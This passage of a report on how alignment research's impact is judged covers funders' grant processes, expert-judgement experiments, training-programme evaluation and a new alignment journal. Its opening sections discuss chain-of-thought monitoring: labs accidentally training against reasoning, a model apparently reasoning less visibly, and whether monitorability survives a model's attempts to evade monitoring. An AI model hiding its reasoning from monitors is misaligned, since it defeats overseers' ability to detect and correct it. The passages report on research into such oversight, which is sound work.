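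Google's policy is also firmer than the paper's advice, and its accidental experiment gave the company its own evidence. Google's staff may have noticed and analysed the accident because of the paper, or they may have done so anyway. A dated internal proposal to penalise reasoning, withdrawn because of the 2025 papers, would show that the papers shaped the policy. So would a statement by the people who set the policy, like Murray Shanahan's acknowledgement of the "Simulators" post. Without either, the public documents show shared people, shared concerns and a consistent practice, but not that the papers caused that practice.

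OpenAI has a similar policy. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, its staff disclosed that they had sometimes graded the chain of thought (CoT) by mistake during reinforcement learning (RL). They found no clear loss of monitorability but still aimed to avoid such grading. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made the same mistake in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was at least Anthropic's second such incident.

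Google, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose staff helped write the position paper, all describe this kind of training as an accident. This suggests the large companies share a norm against it, though it cannot show where the norm came from. The incidents also show that a written policy is weak evidence of what happens in training.

The OpenAI disclosure includes a clearer case of influence. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI staff sent Redwood an early draft, discussed it in detail and changed it to address the most important criticisms. In this case, an outsider can tell what OpenAI first wrote, what Redwood objected to and that the text changed as a result. However, the criticisms changed a publication rather than the training of a model, and no citation database would record that influence.

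### From the position paper to European rules

The position paper has also been linked to regulation. When safety researchers noticed in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text, Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the paper. She added that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, the reporting the paper asked for becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office.

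The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, five days before the paper appeared on arXiv, so the arXiv posting cannot have influenced the published code. The drafters could have learned of the idea from earlier work or from the paper's authors. Yoshua Bengio, for example, helped lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter and was also an author of the paper. If the idea reached the drafters through a conversation with an author, that would be influence by a researcher rather than by the paper.

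The advice may also change. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) starts from the position paper's description of monitoring as a fragile opportunity, but argues that developers should train models to make their reasoning more informative. The training improved monitorability both in models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor and in models where it had not. It is unclear whether the gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. If a company adopted this method, it would depart from the position paper's advice to leave the reasoning alone, partly because of research the paper had inspired. Anyone who measured the paper's influence by whether companies followed its advice would count this as a failure.

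### Why documents can mislead

Officials and companies sometimes choose references after deciding what to do. A ministry that already wants compulsory testing can ask its staff to find papers in favour of it, and the published document will look much the same as if the papers had persuaded the minister. Dates can rule this influence out if the announcement came before the research. Earlier drafts are better evidence because they can show whether a recommendation changed after someone read a paper. A document that discusses contrary findings is also more likely to come from a real search for evidence, though a careful advocate may include a few.

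Institutions also cite themselves. When a company's system card uses a test that its own researchers developed, this shows that the test has been useful inside the company, but not that outsiders value it. Policy indexes have the same problem, because a think tank can publish a study and then cite it in five policy briefs. Counting references by outsiders separately would help.

In AI safety, it is often hard to tell who is an outsider. Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute when the position paper came out. Later, while at OpenAI, he contributed to the company's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki also co-wrote. The later work measures how well models reason without writing anything down, a kind of test the position paper had called for. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they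 grow more intelligent. OpenAI also calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. This is strong evidence that the idea matters inside the company but poor evidence of independent uptake, since some of the same people were involved in both the position paper and OpenAI's later work.

Much of companies' internal use of alignment research never becomes public. Companies have little reason to publish ideas they considered and dropped, and some of those ideas may reveal commercial secrets. Research that prevents a mistake is therefore less likely to leave a public record than research that leads to a new test in a system card.

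Companies also review what staff may publish, which discourages some projects from being started. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was sound. A former researcher also described a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. If that is typical, public documents will understate how much a company uses research that exposes problems with its models, and projects that were never started will leave no documents.

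These accounts come from former staff at one company, and conditions have differed over time. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure. Google and OpenAI have also disclosed embarrassing mistakes in how they trained their models, so review does not keep every unwelcome finding private. But the companies choose which mistakes to disclose, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar findings they have withheld.

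## How do funders judge the impact of alignment research?

Funders usually have to judge alignment research before anyone has done it, when there are no citations, downloads or policy documents to examine. Once the grantee has spent the money, the funder can ask whether the grant made a difference, but this requires different evidence about what happened and what would have happened without the grant. Funders can learn little about how well they chose from a single result, because a sensible grant can fail and a careless one can succeed.

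### Who decides, and on what evidence

Much of the field's money comes from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how the funder usually decides on grants. An investigator finds a promising person or organisation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If those colleagues are interested, the investigator typically spends one to three months asking about the planned work, the likely obstacles and the budget, which takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then writes a fuller case, and a manager and senior leaders decide. Partner foundations carry out legal checks before they pay, but more than 99.5 per cent of the grants that reach this stage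 go through.

The decision therefore depends mainly on one person's written argument and on what senior staff think of it. Citations, votes and downloads have no formal role, though an investigator may mention them. In a call for proposals on AI governance, Open Philanthropy listed its criteria as theory of change (the steps through which a project is meant to have its effect), track record, strategic judgement, risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Publications could count towards a track record, but the other criteria require opinions or estimates.

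Coefficient Giving does not normally require written reports from grantees. The grant investigator checks in with most of them, often every six months, and looks at progress more closely if the grant comes up for renewal. A grantee who never asks for more money may therefore get little scrutiny.

Manifund, a funding platform, gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who decide what to fund. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund looks for regrantors with good taste, spare time and a supply of promising projects, and many of its best ones have worked at AI companies. FAR.AI gives grants to academics and independent researchers. Its *Grantmaking* (undated) explains that it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has little capacity to evaluate applications. Neither organisation mentions using citation counts.

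The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, uses software to combine several people's judgements. Each recommender enters how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant, and the software calculates proposed grants. An applicant can get money if one recommender values it very highly, even if the others are unimpressed. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, has an advisory board of prominent outside researchers.

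### Scoring an application

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes much smaller grants, averaging about $35,000. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like*, from August 2023, describes how it chose:

1. The fund assigns the application to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighs its benefits, drawbacks and cost.
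2. The principal investigator gives it a score from −5 to +5.
3. Other managers may add scores of their own.
4. The fund makes the grant if the average score is above a threshold.

An application that scored 3.5 from the principal investigator and 3.0 and 2.0 from two colleagues would average 2.83. The fund would have approved it under the threshold of 2.5 used until July 2023, but rejected it in August, when the threshold was 2.9. The threshold rose because the fund had less money and more good applications, so a rejection is poor evidence about the quality of a proposal.

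Managers mainly try to work out whether an application will clear the threshold, and they score the obvious cases less carefully, so the scores do not measure value for money. A grant scored 4 may be worth far more than twice as much as one scored 2, or hardly any more.

For applications near the threshold, much depends on the applicant. Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, described a typical applicant in this group as a recent graduate of a leading university whose proposal the managers do not find particularly compelling. Signs of more dedication, a better track record or exceptional talent would help the application, while signs of deceit or recklessness would hurt it. In an example the fund invented based on real applications, a doctoral student wants $2,000 to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference, but the managers do not think the research is particularly impactful.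 The fund would pay for this only if it had more money than ever before, so being accepted by the conference did little to help the application.

Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had little time to assess each grant. In Zhang (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, fund manager Oliver Habryka estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, that is 12 hours per grant, or three to four hours per application. One manager guessed that they made explicit cost-effectiveness calculations for 5 to 20 per cent of grants.

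### A cost-effectiveness estimate

Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, made a rough calculation for GovAI, an AI governance research centre to which Open Philanthropy had given $429,770 in 2018 for its work at Oxford. He assumed that GovAI would reduce the risk of a catastrophe mainly through its influence on DeepMind, and multiplied four guesses about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He then replaced each guess with a range that he thought 90 per cent likely to contain the true value.

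| Input | First guess | Range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 33% |
| Chance that it is built in Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% | 7% |
| Chance that DeepMind builds it, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% | under 1% |
| GovAI's improvement to the chance that it goes well | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 60% |

The first guesses give

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162

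or a reduction in risk of about 0.16 percentage points. Sempere prints half that figure. For the ranges he prints 0.52 points, but multiplying their averages gives only about 0.05. Small slips like these can change an estimate tenfold, and readers rarely redo the arithmetic.

The last column shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of the answer. Because the inputs multiply, what matters is the ratio between the top and bottom of each range:

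share = [ln(high / low)]² / Σ[ln(high / low)]²

GovAI's own effect dominates because its range covers a factor of 100, and it is also the input with the weakest support. Sempere chose 5 points mostly because Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had become DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance. He called this method "very crude".

To decide whether GovAI was worth funding, Sempere used another writer's estimate that donors should pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01-point reduction in existential risk. At that price, GovAI is easily worth funding even if its effect is at the bottom of the range. If the improvement is 0.1 points and the other first guesses are unchanged, its work would be worth at least $32 million, or 75 times the 2018 grant. GovAI could fail this test only if it had almost no effect or did harm. Almost any group with a small positive effect on DeepMind would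 pass too, so the calculation doesn't help funders much in choosing between a good group and a mediocre one.

Sempere still preferred such estimates for important decisions because a critic can see and challenge each step, which is an advantage over a single score from −5 to +5.

The method works much better for outcomes that are easy to count, such as dollars donated, than for alignment research, which has no comparable unit. Coefficient Giving's *Going bigger* reports on ten organisations that persuade people to donate to charity, which moved about $14 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving calculated a return of about five times its spending, after adjusting for the quality of the charities and for money that people would have given anyway.

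### Do informed judges agree?

If experts agreed about the value of past research, funders could reasonably rely on their opinions. Sempere ran two experiments to test whether experts agree. In the first, described in the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (March 2022), six researchers each spent one or two hours judging 15 works, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They used a program to compare two works at a time, estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other.

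Sempere set the value of a paper on variants of Goodhart's law at 1 and calculated the others from the chains of comparisons that led to it. If three chains made a work 60, 20 and 25 times as valuable as that paper, he used their geometric mean:

(60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 31

The judges ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed greatly about their relative value. Fin Moorhouse judged the most valuable work to be worth about 130,000 times as much as the least valuable, while Gavin Leech put the ratio at about four trillion. A commenter defended such numbers by comparing a wiki stub with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If the stub has 100,000 times fewer readers, concerns a problem a thousand times less important and makes a thousand times fewer new points, the ratio is already 100 billion.

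The judges also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's step-by-step comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Part of the problem was that Sempere had not made clear whether "value" meant a work's total value or only what would have been lost without it. According to one commenter, a deeper problem is that a work's impact often depends on a few specific events, such as whether it changed one funder's decision, and people have little intuition about these unless they have studied the case.

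In the second experiment, six judges estimated the value of the nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. This time Sempere specified that they should judge each grant's value after the fact, compared with what would have happened without it. A grant to an excellent project that would have found money elsewhere might therefore be worth little.

The judges first compared pairs of grants. They then compared each grant with others of its kind and, through those, with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Five judges used both methods, so Sempere could compare a judge's two estimates for the same grant in 45 cases. In 19 of them, the judge's two 90 per cent confidence ranges did not overlap.

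The judges then discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again, dividing roughly 100 points among the grants. For the first grant on the list, the narrowest of their final ranges ran from 48 to 90 and the widest from 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere noted that all six ranges overlap, though the widest would overlap with almost any other. One judge's range went down to −16, which means the judge thought the grant might have done harm.

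The discussion probably brought the judges closer to agreement, either because they shared what they knew or because some deferred to others. Sempere had also given them all a briefing that included his own opinions. He suggested checking the result with a separate group, which would show whether the agreement came from evidence or from this particular group of judges.

Many of the judges attributed most of the value to a single grant and considered several others nearly worthless. If they are right, a funder's record depends on whether it finds a few exceptional grants, and the portfolio's average score is not very informative.

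### Later funding as evidence

In its 2026 fundraising appeal, Manifund cites one exceptional grant as evidence of its impact. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving had ever made. Manifund calculates that if its early grant had bought shares in a startup, they would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regrantors had given away in total.

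The $160 million is good evidence that the regrantors spotted an organisation that a much larger funder would later want to support. If Timaeus would not have started without the early grant, the grant may also have made a large difference. But the grant gave Manifund no shares, so Manifund did not receive $7.6 million to spend on other projects. The calculation also treats the later money as a result when it is a cost of research, so it would still show a 53-fold return if the merged organisation spent all of it and discovered nothing useful.

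Later funding is most convincing as evidence of impact when the second funder decided independently. In this case, the people involved overlap. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, was one of the four regrantors, and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus has said that MATS probably brought forward the group's research agenda by more than a year. Coefficient Giving funds both MATS and the merged organisation. Manifund and MATS can therefore each present Timaeus as a success, partly on the basis of the same decision by Coefficient Giving. That decision may have been right, but it should be counted only once.

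The argument becomes circular if the second funder treats the first grant as a sign of quality and the first funder then cites the second grant as proof of good judgement. Both are then relying on each other's opinion without having tested the research. Coefficient Giving presumably looked at much more than Manifund's early support before it committed $160 million, but outsiders cannot see how much weight it gave to the group's results.

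Credit is also hard to divide among funders. Manifund's regrantors gave Apollo Research $335,000 in 2023, after other funders had given it $2 million. Manifund estimates a tenfold return on that grant, based on the money Apollo later raised, but admits that the example is less exciting because others had funded Apollo first. If every early funder claims full credit for the later growth, the same growth is counted more than once.

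Manifund's appeal includes better evidence about other grants, because it describes work that other people took up, and readers can check this without relying on another funder's opinion. Joseph Bloom received $25,000 for six months of independent work and used it to release SAELens, the library for training sparse autoencoders. A $190,000 grant paid for questions that became a standard test of whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge.

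### Can a few successes prove a programme's value?

Manifund argues that because giving depends on hits, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". The idea of hits-based giving comes from venture capital. A speaker for Open Philanthropy (2017) said that a funder might be content for nine of ten bets to achieve nothing, as long as the tenth succeeded on a large enough scale.

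This is a sound reason to make risky grants, but it doesn't allow a funder to ignore the failures. Suppose a successful grant produces 20 times its cost in value and every other grant produces nothing. A funder who succeeds once in 10 grants gets back twice what it spends. One who succeeds once in 40 gets back only half. After ten grants, the first has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success to advertise, and the second has a 22 per cent chance:

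1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

A success therefore roughly triples the prior odds that the funder is the good one, which is useful evidence but well short of proof. To estimate the success rate, a reader needs the whole list of grants, which Manifund publishes. But Manifund chose most of its examples by asking an AI system to rank the grants in retrospect and taking the top five and the eighth.

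### What training programmes report

Training programmes have a similar problem, since they usually advertise how many of their graduates now work in AI safety. Coefficient Giving cites MATS as a successful early bet. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that grew into MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

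*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined what 17 such programmes had published. None had compared its participants with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

MATS was among the more open programmes. In one alumni survey, 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. That figure combines very different degrees of confidence, and only 46 per cent of alumni replied. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if no non-respondents would have agreed, to 90 per cent, if all of them would have. *Where do MATS alumni go* warns that the 123 respondents to a later survey were mostly engaged or successful alumni.

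MATS accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so its alumni were very promising before they arrived. In the earlier survey, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this keen would probably have entered alignment anyway, and that the programme may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. She adds that even if a graduate would not have got a job without the programme, the employer might have hired someone equally good. None of the 17 programmes had published evidence on this second point.

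The programmes already have much of the data for a better study. They score their applicants, and those just above the cut-off are probably much like those just below it. A regression discontinuity design uses this to estimate

effect = average outcome just above the cut-off − average outcome just below it

Suppose 16 of the 20 people who barely got in are working on AI safety 18 months later, and so are 13 of the 20 who barely missed out. The programme would advertise the 80 per cent figure, but the estimate is that it raised the share working on AI safety by 15 percentage points. With groups this small, chance alone would often produce such a gap, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling data from several programmes. The result would apply only to applicants near the cut-off, since the strongest applicants might gain more from a programme or need it less.

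Kidd replied that MATS exists mainly to get talented people into the field quickly. On that view, a programme can be valuable even if its graduates would have entered the field a year later without it. He also said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal studies of MATS, none of them public, and that outside evaluators might lack the necessary technical knowledge. MATS considered a randomised trial a poor use of time because it would mean turning away strong applicants when AGI may be only a few years away. That objection has some force against randomising admissions, but much less against the comparison with near misses, since that uses existing records and doesn't require turning anyone away.

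### Asking people what influenced them

Open Philanthropy tried to measure influence by asking the people influenced. Between September and November 2020, it surveyed people who worked on, or were interested in, problems it considered important for the long-term future, including AI risk. Its advisers helped choose 242 people whose careers they thought especially valuable, and 217 replied. It paid each respondent $200 for a survey that probably took about three hours.

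Respondents first described whatever had most increased their positive impact on the world. They then rated 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms. Each rating added 1 point for helping slightly, 3 for helping and 10 for helping a lot, or subtracted the same numbers for harm. This method can detect influence through a conversation or a blog post that no citation database would record. Among the influences that Open Philanthropy could categorise, organisations received about 40 per cent of the credit, particular people 30 per cent, and books, articles and posts about 15 per cent. Some individual writers, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, had mattered more to the respondents than some organisations.

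Respondents' answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when they chose from a list of influences, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences unaided. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth chose a top influence from the list that they had left out of their own top factors, and passed over one they had included. Seeing a list may remind people of influences they had forgotten, or it may lead them to name organisations they like. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism and related ideas in 2015 on average, so many were reconstructing events from years before.

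Open Philanthropy had invited people whose careers were going well, which left out anyone who had read the same posts or attended the same workshops and then lost interest. Some of the advisers who suggested names worked at organisations on the list. Open Philanthropy could see who gave each answer, and it funded some of the organisations that respondents were rating. Its staff recommended mostly ignoring its own high ranking.

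Open Philanthropy also gave more weight to respondents whose careers it considered more valuable. OpenAI did much better with these weights, because its employees tended to have high weights and to rate their employer well. The weighting is reasonable if the guesses about careers were right, but it means the funder's opinions affected the measurement as well as the choice of respondents.

How concentrated impact appears to be depends partly on the range of ratings people can give. In Open Philanthropy's survey, the highest-rated influences received about 40 times as many points as the lowest. Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few influences were more than 100 times as important as the rest, and concluded that impact was more evenly spread than that. But no respondent could rate one helpful influence more than ten times as highly as another. Sempere's program had no such limit,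 and one judge's highest value was trillions of times the lowest.

### A small circle of funders

An organisation with grants from several funders may have fewer independent supporters than it seems, because some funders get money from the same source. Open Philanthropy historically provided about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, and the fund's chair in 2023 also worked at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also provided the $12 million that funds FAR.AI's grants.

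Funders' decisions are at least partly independent. In 2023, one grantmaker estimated that only about 10 per cent of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes, and Habryka said he disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's decisions. At the time, Open Philanthropy had only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants, so the lack of a grant from it might mean only that nobody had had time to look at the work.

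Personal ties are common too. The Coefficient Giving letter that praises MATS discloses in a footnote that the chief executive's wife had recently joined its staff. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* invites fellows to help lead grant investigations as junior grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS. The field is so small that banning every such tie would exclude many of the people who understand the research. Disclosure helps readers allow for a conflict of interest, but it doesn't provide an independent opinion.

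Funders also influence which research people propose. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites and warned of a high bar for some others. It encouraged applicants with several interests to choose a starred topic. The high-bar topics included conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. An essay like Janus's "Simulators" would have fitted the call badly, however influential it later became.

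Open Philanthropy admitted that its list of research topics was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". If researchers follow such a list, the favoured topics will produce more papers, tools and successful careers, and counting these later will seem to confirm that the funder chose well. Some of the successes will be real, but nobody will know what the neglected topics might have produced with the same money.

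Coefficient Giving's chief executive warns against funders thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. Yet since the organisation's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026, its staff have moved some of their time from that call to finding and filling gaps themselves. This can create organisations that no applicant would have proposed, but it makes the field depend more on what a few people notice.

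Regranting spreads funding decisions among more people. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because these people know of projects the professional has never heard of. This is plausible for small grants to little-known researchers. But regranting also makes personal connections more important, which disadvantages applicants without them.

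### The case for expert judgement

Relying on indicators would not remove these problems. A new researcher has no citations, and a proposal has no downloads. Work that is popular or easy to use gets more karma and stars, so a funder who followed them would pass over difficult theory. An expert can read an unfinished argument and see that it might solve an important problem before anyone else notices.

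Zhang argued that whoever leads a fund for a technical field should know the field well, even if they are not among its best scientists. Otherwise, mediocre scientists or people without technical training may set the research agenda. The argument is strongest for unusual proposals, where there is the least information for a mechanical rule to use.

But expert judgement also needs checking, which is hard to do in alignment. Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good*, distinguishes research that is good because it works from research that is good because good researchers approve of it. Ruby believes that only the second test can be used for aligning superintelligent AI, since nobody can yet try out the solutions. If so, experts owe their standing partly to the approval of other experts, and a mistake they all share could last a long time.

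Funders could still test parts of their judgement. In its programme for charitable fundraising, Coefficient Giving compares grantees' results with the forecasts it made when it approved the grants. An alignment funder could record similar forecasts, such as that another laboratory will use a new tool within two years or that a theorem will lead to an experiment. It could publish how often they came true, including for failed grants.

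## How do researchers, employers and journals judge it?

Employers and journal editors usually have finished work to read, so judging is easier for them than for a funder with only a proposal. But they still have to choose what to read and whom to ask about it. In most sciences, a publication list helps because reviewers have already checked each paper on it. Many alignment researchers have no such list, so colleagues and employers look for other evidence.

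### Reputation and public work

Personal recommendation is often the quickest way to judge a researcher. A former colleague can tell an employer whether someone finishes projects and admits mistakes, which a publication list cannot show. But this doesn't help with an applicant whom none of the employer's contacts have met. Transformer cites METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, as an example of how closely the field's organisations are connected. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

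An employer considering a stranger can read their forum posts, run their code or set a short trial task. A post with a long comment thread also shows how its author responds to criticism. This evidence favours people who are free to publish. Someone who has spent three years on confidential work at an AI company may have almost nothing to show.

Employers can also mistake attention for quality. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Transformer that researchers have less reason to publish at conferences if their standing depends mostly on "how many Twitter likes you get". Branch and colleagues' trial showed that one post by a well-followed scientist can double a paper's tweets, so an employer who judges applicants by likes is partly measuring their connections.

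### What a curated survey adds

A newcomer with no colleagues to ask can start with a survey. The best known, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the consultancy Arb Research, organises about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. For each agenda, it typically explains how the work is supposed to reduce risk and names some of the people involved. Many entries also list funders and published criticism, which a citation count would not show. The entry on tests for deceptive behaviour, for example, includes the objection that the test scenarios are "artificial and contrived".

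Arb's team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and everything by about 120 safety researchers. They added all Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong posts about AI and a year of Twitter posts. A language model filtered the links, but it systematically left things out, so people went through a broader selection by hand. Ten friends in the field then reviewed the draft, and the team asked 50 specialists to quickly check the parts covering their own areas.

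The team spent about two hours on each entry. If an entry means one agenda, that is around ten minutes per link, which is enough to work out what a paper is about but rarely enough to check a proof or rerun an experiment. The team calls the review shallow for this reason, and says its members are specialists in almost none of the work they reviewed.

Arb's team also left out policy, strategy, misuse and security, as well as private documents and Discord discussions. They tried to include early work that is hard to describe, but say they mostly failed and captured problems that someone could already write a paper about. As the team warns, being left out of the review is therefore weak evidence against a researcher. An employer who used the review as a list of approved names would also favour the 120 people whose papers Arb chose to collect in full.

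The number of links rose from about 300 in 2024 to about 800 in 2025. Arb estimates that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year, which would have taken 300 links to only 360, so most of the increase probably came from searching harder.

Unlike the LessWrong Review, Arb's survey does not rank the work it includes, and it came out too soon to show which results would last. But it lists inactive agendas in a "graveyard", which is useful to anyone choosing a research topic because researchers rarely publish a paper saying they have abandoned an agenda.

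### A journal for alignment

Researchers have long discussed starting a journal that would give alignment work expert review. One commenter on an earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, doubted that a journal would help. They said reviewers of their physics papers had given only one useful piece of feedback, about a typo in an equation, and they thought peer review mainly controlled access to status.

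*An alignment journal coming soon* announced a new journal intended to quickly review foundational research that existing venues serve badly. The journal's founders think that traditional journals have too little expertise in alignment and that conferences overvalue short-term performance. They accept that forums are fast, but argue that only the most popular posts get deep expert review.

In September 2026, the editors of *The Alignment Journal* began inviting selected authors to submit papers. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that submission was now open to everyone. The journal's home page that day listed four papers under review, which together had three of the nine reviewers they needed. Any researcher can volunteer to review a listed paper, but the editors decide whether to accept the offer.

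The Alignment Journal has three main criteria:

- **Correctness.** Proofs and methods must be sound, and serious caveats must be prominent, in the abstract if necessary.
- **Insight.** The paper must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems. A higher benchmark score is not enough, but a new synthesis of known results can be.
- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

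The first two concern quality, while the third is closer to a forecast of influence, since the editors must guess who will want the paper before anyone has used it.

A paper's main claim should matter beyond the particular model or dataset it used. The editors therefore expect to decline benchmark papers without sending them to reviewers. They will also decline attacks and defences that do not engage with theory, surveys without deep synthesis, and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. For now, they are unlikely to review work on AI governance or on how people interact with AI.

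These rules might have excluded some of the field's most influential work. The editors decline interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish, and nostalgebraist's logit lens post closely fits that description. Janus's "Simulators" would have had to count as "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong", and reviewers could easily disagree about whether it does. The emergent misalignment paper would have had a better chance, because the journal welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced models. A researcher may therefore have no papers in the journal only because of their subject.

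A forum post alone does not qualify either. Authors must first put their paper on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers, under their own names. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server does not accept, which should help authors whose essays arXiv would treat as position papers. Each published article gets a DOI, so citation databases can record it.

### What reviewers tell readers

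Most journals publish an accepted paper without its reviews, so readers learn only that it passed. The Alignment Journal plans to publish each paper with a second abstract, now called a review summary, written by one of the paper's reviewers. The summary describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and says who should read it. The authors need not agree with it. If they object and the editors cannot find wording that both sides accept, the authors can withdraw the paper.

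The founders tried this on the *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a publication for papers from a series of alignment conferences. According to an account of the project, also titled *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the first issue had nine workshop papers. The second came from ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference. The founders had expected reviewers and authors to quarrel over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict.

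One ODYSSEY paper, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, gives conditions under which a very wide, untrained neural network behaves like a random function. Its anonymous reviewer called the result a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known work. Another reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that Abram Demski's theorems on decision theory needed strong assumptions and that readers who wanted surprising mathematics might be disappointed. He still recommended the paper to people interested in how to evaluate decision theories. A hiring committee would learn much more from reviews like these than from a line on a CV.

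Reviewers know who the authors are, so they may still treat a paper more kindly if it has a famous name on it. They stay anonymous to the authors until the journal accepts the paper, when it normally publishes their names. Under the plan, reviewers of rejected papers remain anonymous, but the authors may publish the discussion if they think the review was unfair. The journal lists papers under review, so outsiders can also work out which ones were never published.

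### Paying for reviews

At ODYSSEY, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. They expected an average of $300 per review and 2.5 reviews per paper:

2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850 per paper

When the organisers reported this figure, they had not yet paid anyone or asked reviewers what they thought of the scheme. They noticed that first reports arrived promptly and that replies after the conference were slower. The prospect of payment may have encouraged the prompt reports, but so could the conference deadline, and the organisers had no unpaid group for comparison.

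For the journal, the founders suggested a more elaborate starting point:

payment = q(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a

Here p is the number of pages without appendices, q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, and w is the number of weeks the review arrives before the four-week deadline. The last term adds $300 for the reviewer abstract. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, sent in a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one sent in two weeks early would earn $1,500 with the abstract. The founders considered an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable because they estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

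There is some evidence that paying reviewers helps a little. Peer Review Congress' *Organizers and Advisory Board* summarises a trial at a medical journal in which 50 per cent of reviewers who were offered money completed their review, compared with 42 per cent of the others. The median report arrived in 11 days instead of 12. Editors gave both groups' reviews a median rating of 75 out of 100. The trial does not directly test the alignment journal's formula, which pays extra for quality, because the medical journal may not have done so.

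The founders list several risks. Payment can make people less willing to help for free, and reviewers may suspect that editors pay more to their friends or for favourable reports. Outsiders may see the scheme as another way for researchers to collect charitable money. Some reviewers, including many government employees and foreign students, cannot accept payment. The founders offered to give these reviewers' fees to charity, but admitted that this was a weaker incentive.

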